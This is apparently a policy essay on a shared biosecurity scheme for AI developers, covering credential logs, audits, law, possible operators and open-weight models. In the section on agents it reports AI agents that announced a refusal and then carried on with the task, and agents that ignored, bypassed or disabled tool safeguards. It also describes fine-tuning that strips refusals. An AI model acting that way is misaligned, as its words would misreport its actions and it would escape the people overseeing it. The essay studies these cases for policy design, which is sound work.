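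Such a log doesn't need to contain anyone's research. In Chew's prototype credential system, the log leaves out prompts, DNA sequences and reviewers' notes. An auditor checking revocations needs only the credential's pseudonym, the time and the decision. The prototype allows five minutes for a revocation to take effect, so accepting a credential 20 minutes after it was revoked is a breach.

Hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the developer's log with the issuer's, since each revocation should appear in both. The issuer could also create a credential for a fictional researcher, revoke it and test whether each developer still accepts it.

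Warnings need a different standard, because a developer that receives one is free to decide that the user is harmless. An auditor could check whether the developer reviewed each warning in time, recorded its reasons and passed on corrections. She could also arrange for a warning to be sent about one of her own test accounts. Judging developers by how many accounts they close would reward them for banning innocent people.

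Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and find that the main barriers are institutional. No organisation exists to run the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have the capacity to review the records and act on them. They therefore recommend that policymakers commission a plan for governing the system before paying for more technical work. This advice seems right for biology access, because even a complete log of credential checks is useful only if someone reviews it, and small laboratories could struggle to keep the records.

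### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a company as a whole, including its decision-making and security, because testing one component can mislead. In a biology audit, they would examine how staff approve applicants and who can switch off a classifier.

They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess particular systems. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A biology audit in 2026 can therefore catch mistakes and careless breaches but might not catch a company determined to mislead. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about tools for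 checking AI models in use. Of the 20 he reviews, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

Short access periods also limit what outside evaluators can check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had almost three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was long enough to report a fault and test the correction.

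Auditors also need to be independent of the developers they audit, who usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the US. SecureBio accepts funding for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings.

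### What the law requires in late 2026

The strongest existing duties are in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

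The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, ranging from sending prompts and reading answers to full access to the model's internals. For biology refusals, even the lowest level should include versions of the model with the classifiers off, or testers could miss a fault like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra.

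The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari points out that this threshold does not reflect how people use the model after training. The Act also does not require a developer to follow a refusal policy agreed with its competitors, so a company could leave the shared policy and argue that its own rules reduce the risk equally well.

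American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. If a developer wrote the shared refusal policy into its framework, California could therefore enforce what was otherwise a voluntary promise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

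Six companies signed a White House accord in September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for outside evaluation of the industry's models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such promises could give auditors access, but a company can withdraw them when a finding threatens a release.

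Developers could use contracts to strengthen the duty to accept audits. A credential issuer could require every company that accepts its credentials to admit an auditor, provide test accounts for each tier and publish the main results. A developer that refused would lose access to the shared vetting, so it would have a commercial reason to comply even where no law requires an audit.

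## Who would run the scheme, and what if some developers stay outside?

A shared scheme needs an operator to maintain the list of requests that all members refuse, recognise the bodies that vet researchers, pass on warnings and hear appeals. Developers could give this work to an industry body, a government agency or an independent non-profit. Whichever they choose, some developers will probably stay outside. Some also release open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

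### Three possible operators

The Frontier Model Forum could start running the scheme soonest, because its members already exchange jailbreaks and biology test data and employ many of the people who build the safeguards. But its members would set rules for their competitors, check their own compliance and hear complaints from their own customers. The Forum's founding companies are all American, and no start-ups belong to it. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have the same conflict of interest.

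A government agency would be more independent of the companies and could draw on secret intelligence about threats. Agencies can also test models quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make open-weight 11 days later. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers cyberattacks but not biology.

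Governments write rules much more slowly than they test models, as the 15-month delay to the American policy on DNA orders shows. They also have their own interests, so foreign laboratories may distrust their vetting, and a Chinese developer may suspect an American agency of favouring American companies.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is an example of the third kind of operator. This Geneva non-profit grew out of NTI's work and gives DNA suppliers free screening software. It sells no AI models, so it has less reason to favour any developer, and it can work with companies from many countries. However, it knows more about screening DNA orders than testing AI models, and it cannot fine anyone. If a few large developers paid for most of the scheme, they could also undermine its independence by threatening to withdraw their funding. Multi-year funding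 contracts and a board on which developers hold a minority of seats would weaken that threat.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Government agency | Independent non-profit such as IBBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Strong on models and safeguards | Strong on testing and threats | Strong on biosecurity, weaker on AI models |
| **Legitimacy** | Weak, since companies would judge themselves | Strong at home, weaker abroad | Fairly strong if scientists help govern it |
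| **Speed** | Fast | Fast at testing, slow at making rules | Moderate, since it would have to hire staff |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Commercial | National and political | Dependence on funders |
| **International reach** | Mostly American companies | Its own country and close allies | Potentially the widest |

Dividing the work would use these strengths better than choosing one operator. A non-profit could maintain the list, recognise credential issuers and hear appeals, because those tasks depend most on trust. The Forum could continue to pass on technical warnings, and governments could test models and enforce any legal minimum. The three would need to agree in advance who can suspend a credential or add a refusal in an emergency. Otherwise, each might wait for another to act.

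### Why a developer might stay outside

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, are deciding whether to join. Joining costs a developer 3 units, mainly in lost customers and the expense of vetting. Its refusals prevent some harm, a benefit worth 2 units to each developer and 20 to everyone else. A developer that stays outside pays nothing but still benefits from its competitor's refusals.

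| | B joins | B stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A stays outside** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

Developer A is 1 unit better off outside the scheme whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay outside, even though each would gain 1 unit if both joined and everyone else would gain 40. A reward for joining or a penalty for staying outside would change both decisions if it were worth slightly more than 1 unit, so an incentive does not have to cover the full cost of joining.

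A narrower policy would also help. Few paying customers need answers to the highest-risk requests, so a developer that refused only those might lose 1 unit instead of 3. It would then gain from joining whether or not its competitor did. Refusing dual-use biology requests loses more business, which is another reason to start with a short common minimum.

The calculation changes if an attacker can switch models, as the earlier arithmetic on refusals suggests. One developer's refusals then prevent nothing, and A loses 3 units if it joins alone. But if B has joined, A gains 1 unit by joining too and nothing by staying outside. Each developer's decision therefore depends on whether it expects the other to join. An agreement could address this by taking effect only when a stated number of capable developers have signed.

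### What could make joining worthwhile

Legal duties are the strongest incentive because they do not depend on customers' preferences. *BioTIER* notes that the EU's AI Act is already pushing developers to formalise and standardise how they analyse risk. A company that has to document its biological safeguards anyway gives up less by adopting a shared set, especially if regulators accept it as evidence of compliance. The Act also covers American, Chinese and other foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

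Liability could have a similar effect. If victims of an attack sued a developer, a court might treat the developer's failure to follow a widely used standard as evidence of carelessness. The victims would still have to prove that the model's answers contributed to the attack, which would be difficult if the attacker had used several models and a library. The damages could also exceed everything a small developer owned, and any amount beyond that would do little more to deter it.

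Governments and universities could also buy models only from participating developers, and research funders could make this a condition of their grants. That would not stop anyone from downloading a free model.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends that insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards before backing a client. It also proposes requiring biosafety certification for access to high-risk models. These measures would mainly affect people who do biological work, but an insurer could also ask an AI developer whether it follows the common minimum. However, insurers have no history of claims for AI-assisted pandemics, so they might exclude the risk from their policies instead of charging careless developers more.

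Cloud companies could influence how people use open-weight models. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than most personal computers have, so many users would rent a server. A cloud company could require anyone who offers such a model to the public to run a biology classifier alongside it, and could close the accounts of those who refuse. But it could not easily check a private user's model without inspecting confidential data, and a well-funded attacker could buy the hardware. Smaller models also need much less memory, so fewer of their users would need to rent a server.

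### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The developer of a closed model can fix the model's safeguards after release or suspend a user. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once its parameters were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

This would matter less if open-weight models were years behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares the two on an index of general capability, and CAISI compares them on its own set of tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,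 it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI that also cover biology.

| Source | Open-weight models | Estimated gap | Does it concern biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average | No |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | No |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | No |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | No, only cyber |
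| The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | A few months | Yes, together with cyber |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Models may have seen some of the public questions in training. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), Epoch AI's figure relies on a generous definition of catching up. Developers of closed models also withhold some of their most capable models from the public, so the gap between the best models of each kind could be wider than these figures.

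In biology, the gap between open-weight and closed models was already small on at least one test in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

More recent results allow a rough comparison. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, a closed model, in April 2026. Reflection AI later ran tests with the same names on 13 open-weight models, including its own.

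| Test | Human expert reference | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Beam (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine molecular biology** | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| **Laboratory work with human pathogens** | 31% | 64.7% | 60% | 61% |
| **Rare expert knowledge** | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 37.9% |

Kimi K3 came out about three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on one test and about five percentage points lower on the other two. The two organisations may have used different versions of the questions and different graders, so the score differences do not show how many months apart the models are. Closed models have also improved since April. However, all 13 open-weight models beat the human expert reference on human pathogens. For written troubleshooting questions, open-weight models are already useful enough that restricting closed models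 offers limited protection.

These tests do not show that the models would help a novice make a weapon. In a trial by Reflection AI, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial was too small to establish this, and it had no group working without AI, so it could not measure whether the models helped more than the internet alone.

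### Safeguards that users can remove

Open-weight models can refuse dangerous requests at release. In Reflection AI's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of BioTIER's restricted prompts, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or less. Developers of open-weight models could therefore adopt a common minimum standard and pass its tests when they release a model.

Users can remove those refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites AISI's finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Many users will lack the skill or motivation to do this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Users could also need less skill, since one person can remove the refusals and publish the altered model.

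*The Open-Weight Paradox* opposes restrictions on open-weight models partly because closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers also removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using a service that lets customers train it further. This is a good reason to include such services in a shared policy, but closed models are still easier to protect because their developers can inspect a customer's training data and end the service.

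Open-weight models can also help legitimate users whom closed models refuse. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models refused. Our virologist might also turn to an open-weight model if every closed model wrongly refused her.

An open-weight developer would therefore have to make different promises from a closed one. It could test a model with its refusals removed before release, and delay the release if the model crossed an agreed threshold. It could also leave dangerous data out of the training set. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a paper or textbook containing the answers.

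Another option is to publish a model without its most dangerous capabilities and offer those only to accredited researchers through the developer's servers. *ABC-Bench* suggests this approach for some tasks that agents perform, such as programming laboratory robots. It recommends that safeguards against evading the checks on DNA orders apply to everyone.

The threshold for publication matters because each developer can avoid responsibility by pointing to the others. Reflection AI judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". If every new model is compared with the best one already available, ten small improvements can add up to a large one without any developer having to hold back. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. An operator could set a fixed baseline, such as what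 a novice can achieve with the internet alone.

### Agents that operate biological AI tools

Specialised biological AI tools can design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, but many require users to program and to prepare data carefully. An AI agent can do much of that work. It can choose a tool, prepare the input, run the program and use the result to plan the next step.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warns that AI agents may let less skilled people use existing biological tools, and may help experts combine tools to design something more dangerous than they could otherwise make. The brief draws on expert discussions and describes its concerns as preliminary, so it does not show how likely either outcome is.

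A refusal policy for chatbots would miss part of the risk from AI agents. SecureBio ran nine tests of whether agents can use biological tools to redesign a protein. GPT-5.5 often refused, but in some runs it stated a refusal and then continued, sometimes completing part or all of the task. Under a shared policy, testers would have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring software commands and access to data across several steps, because a single prompt may reveal little.

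Safeguards within the tools are not enough either. The brief cites experiments by RAND in which agents could ignore, bypass or disable them. It also warns that agents may be able to imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software. If our vaccine group asks an agent to run a restricted design tool, both the agent's developer and the tool's provider should therefore check the group's credential and what work its approval covers. The Forum suggests allowing such access for defensive research first.

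This would bring in more participants, including university groups that build tools and have no security staff. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites while keeping their models' parameters private. These companies could adopt credential checks fairly easily. The scheme can't cover tools that people have already downloaded, and an open-weight agent could run them on a private computer without anyone checking the user.

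Controlling new data might limit what later tools can do. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, proposes managing access to the large datasets that future tools will need, most of which do not yet exist. She argues that removing published information from the internet would probably fail and could harm research. It remains unresolved how much data the access controls should cover. Operators could also test whether removing dangerous capabilities from a tool has worked. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) propose testing how well the altered tool models viral sequences and predicts virulence and the effects of mutations.

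### Developers in China and elsewhere

Chinese companies publish several of the most capable open-weight models, so a scheme limited to American developers would leave a large gap. Safeguards vary among Chinese developers, however. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a model may refuse direct questions but carry out practical tasks.

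Z.ai has shown that it will delay a release over a security risk. It published GLM-5.3's parameters only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The concern was cyberattacks, but a developer could use the same procedure for biology. Two weeks is enough for standard tests, but probably not for a laboratory study or for correcting a serious fault and retesting the model.

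An international scheme could begin with tests before publication and warnings about new jailbreaks. Neither would require Chinese and American competitors to share customers' names with each other. Recognising credentials would be harder, because governments may disagree about which institutions do military work. A non-profit could accept credentials from local issuers that meet common standards.

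Europe has similar gaps. Models from the French company Mistral were among the most permissive in the BioTIER study, though European regulators have more influence over Mistral than over a Chinese company that publishes a model without selling anything in Europe. Zhang adds that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back, and that governments have no clear way to restrict an open-weight release. Axios reports that the US administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate such models, but American rules alone would not stop a foreign developer from publishing one.

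### When a partial scheme buys time

A partial scheme can still delay an attacker who needs a capability that only closed models have. If open-weight models trail by four months, refusals on closed models could cause a delay of about that length. The scheme adds almost no protection against misuse of capabilities that open-weight models already provide, which probably include much of the written troubleshooting in the tests above. It offers more protection against misuse of new capabilities, especially those of agents that can carry out long and difficult biological tasks.

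The delay is valuable only if someone uses it to prepare defences. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous new capability in January 2027. If open-weight models lag by four months, they would have it in May, five months before the new American policy on DNA orders takes full effect. A nine-month lag would push that back to October, when the policy takes full effect. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders in cybersecurity less time to prepare. Biological defences usually take even longer to prepare.

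The scheme must also make an attack meaningfully harder. An attacker who has to find an open-weight model, remove its refusals and rent suitable hardware may give up or make a mistake that gets them caught. If a company offers an unrestricted version through an ordinary website, the attacker can skip those steps. Restricting such services through laws and cloud companies' terms may therefore add more protection than making an already strict closed model slightly stricter.

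The policy has to be narrow enough that legitimate scientists stay with participating developers. If closed models refuse ordinary virology, researchers will have good reason to move to open-weight models on their own servers. Developers would then no longer be able to monitor the researchers or anyone misusing the researchers' accounts.
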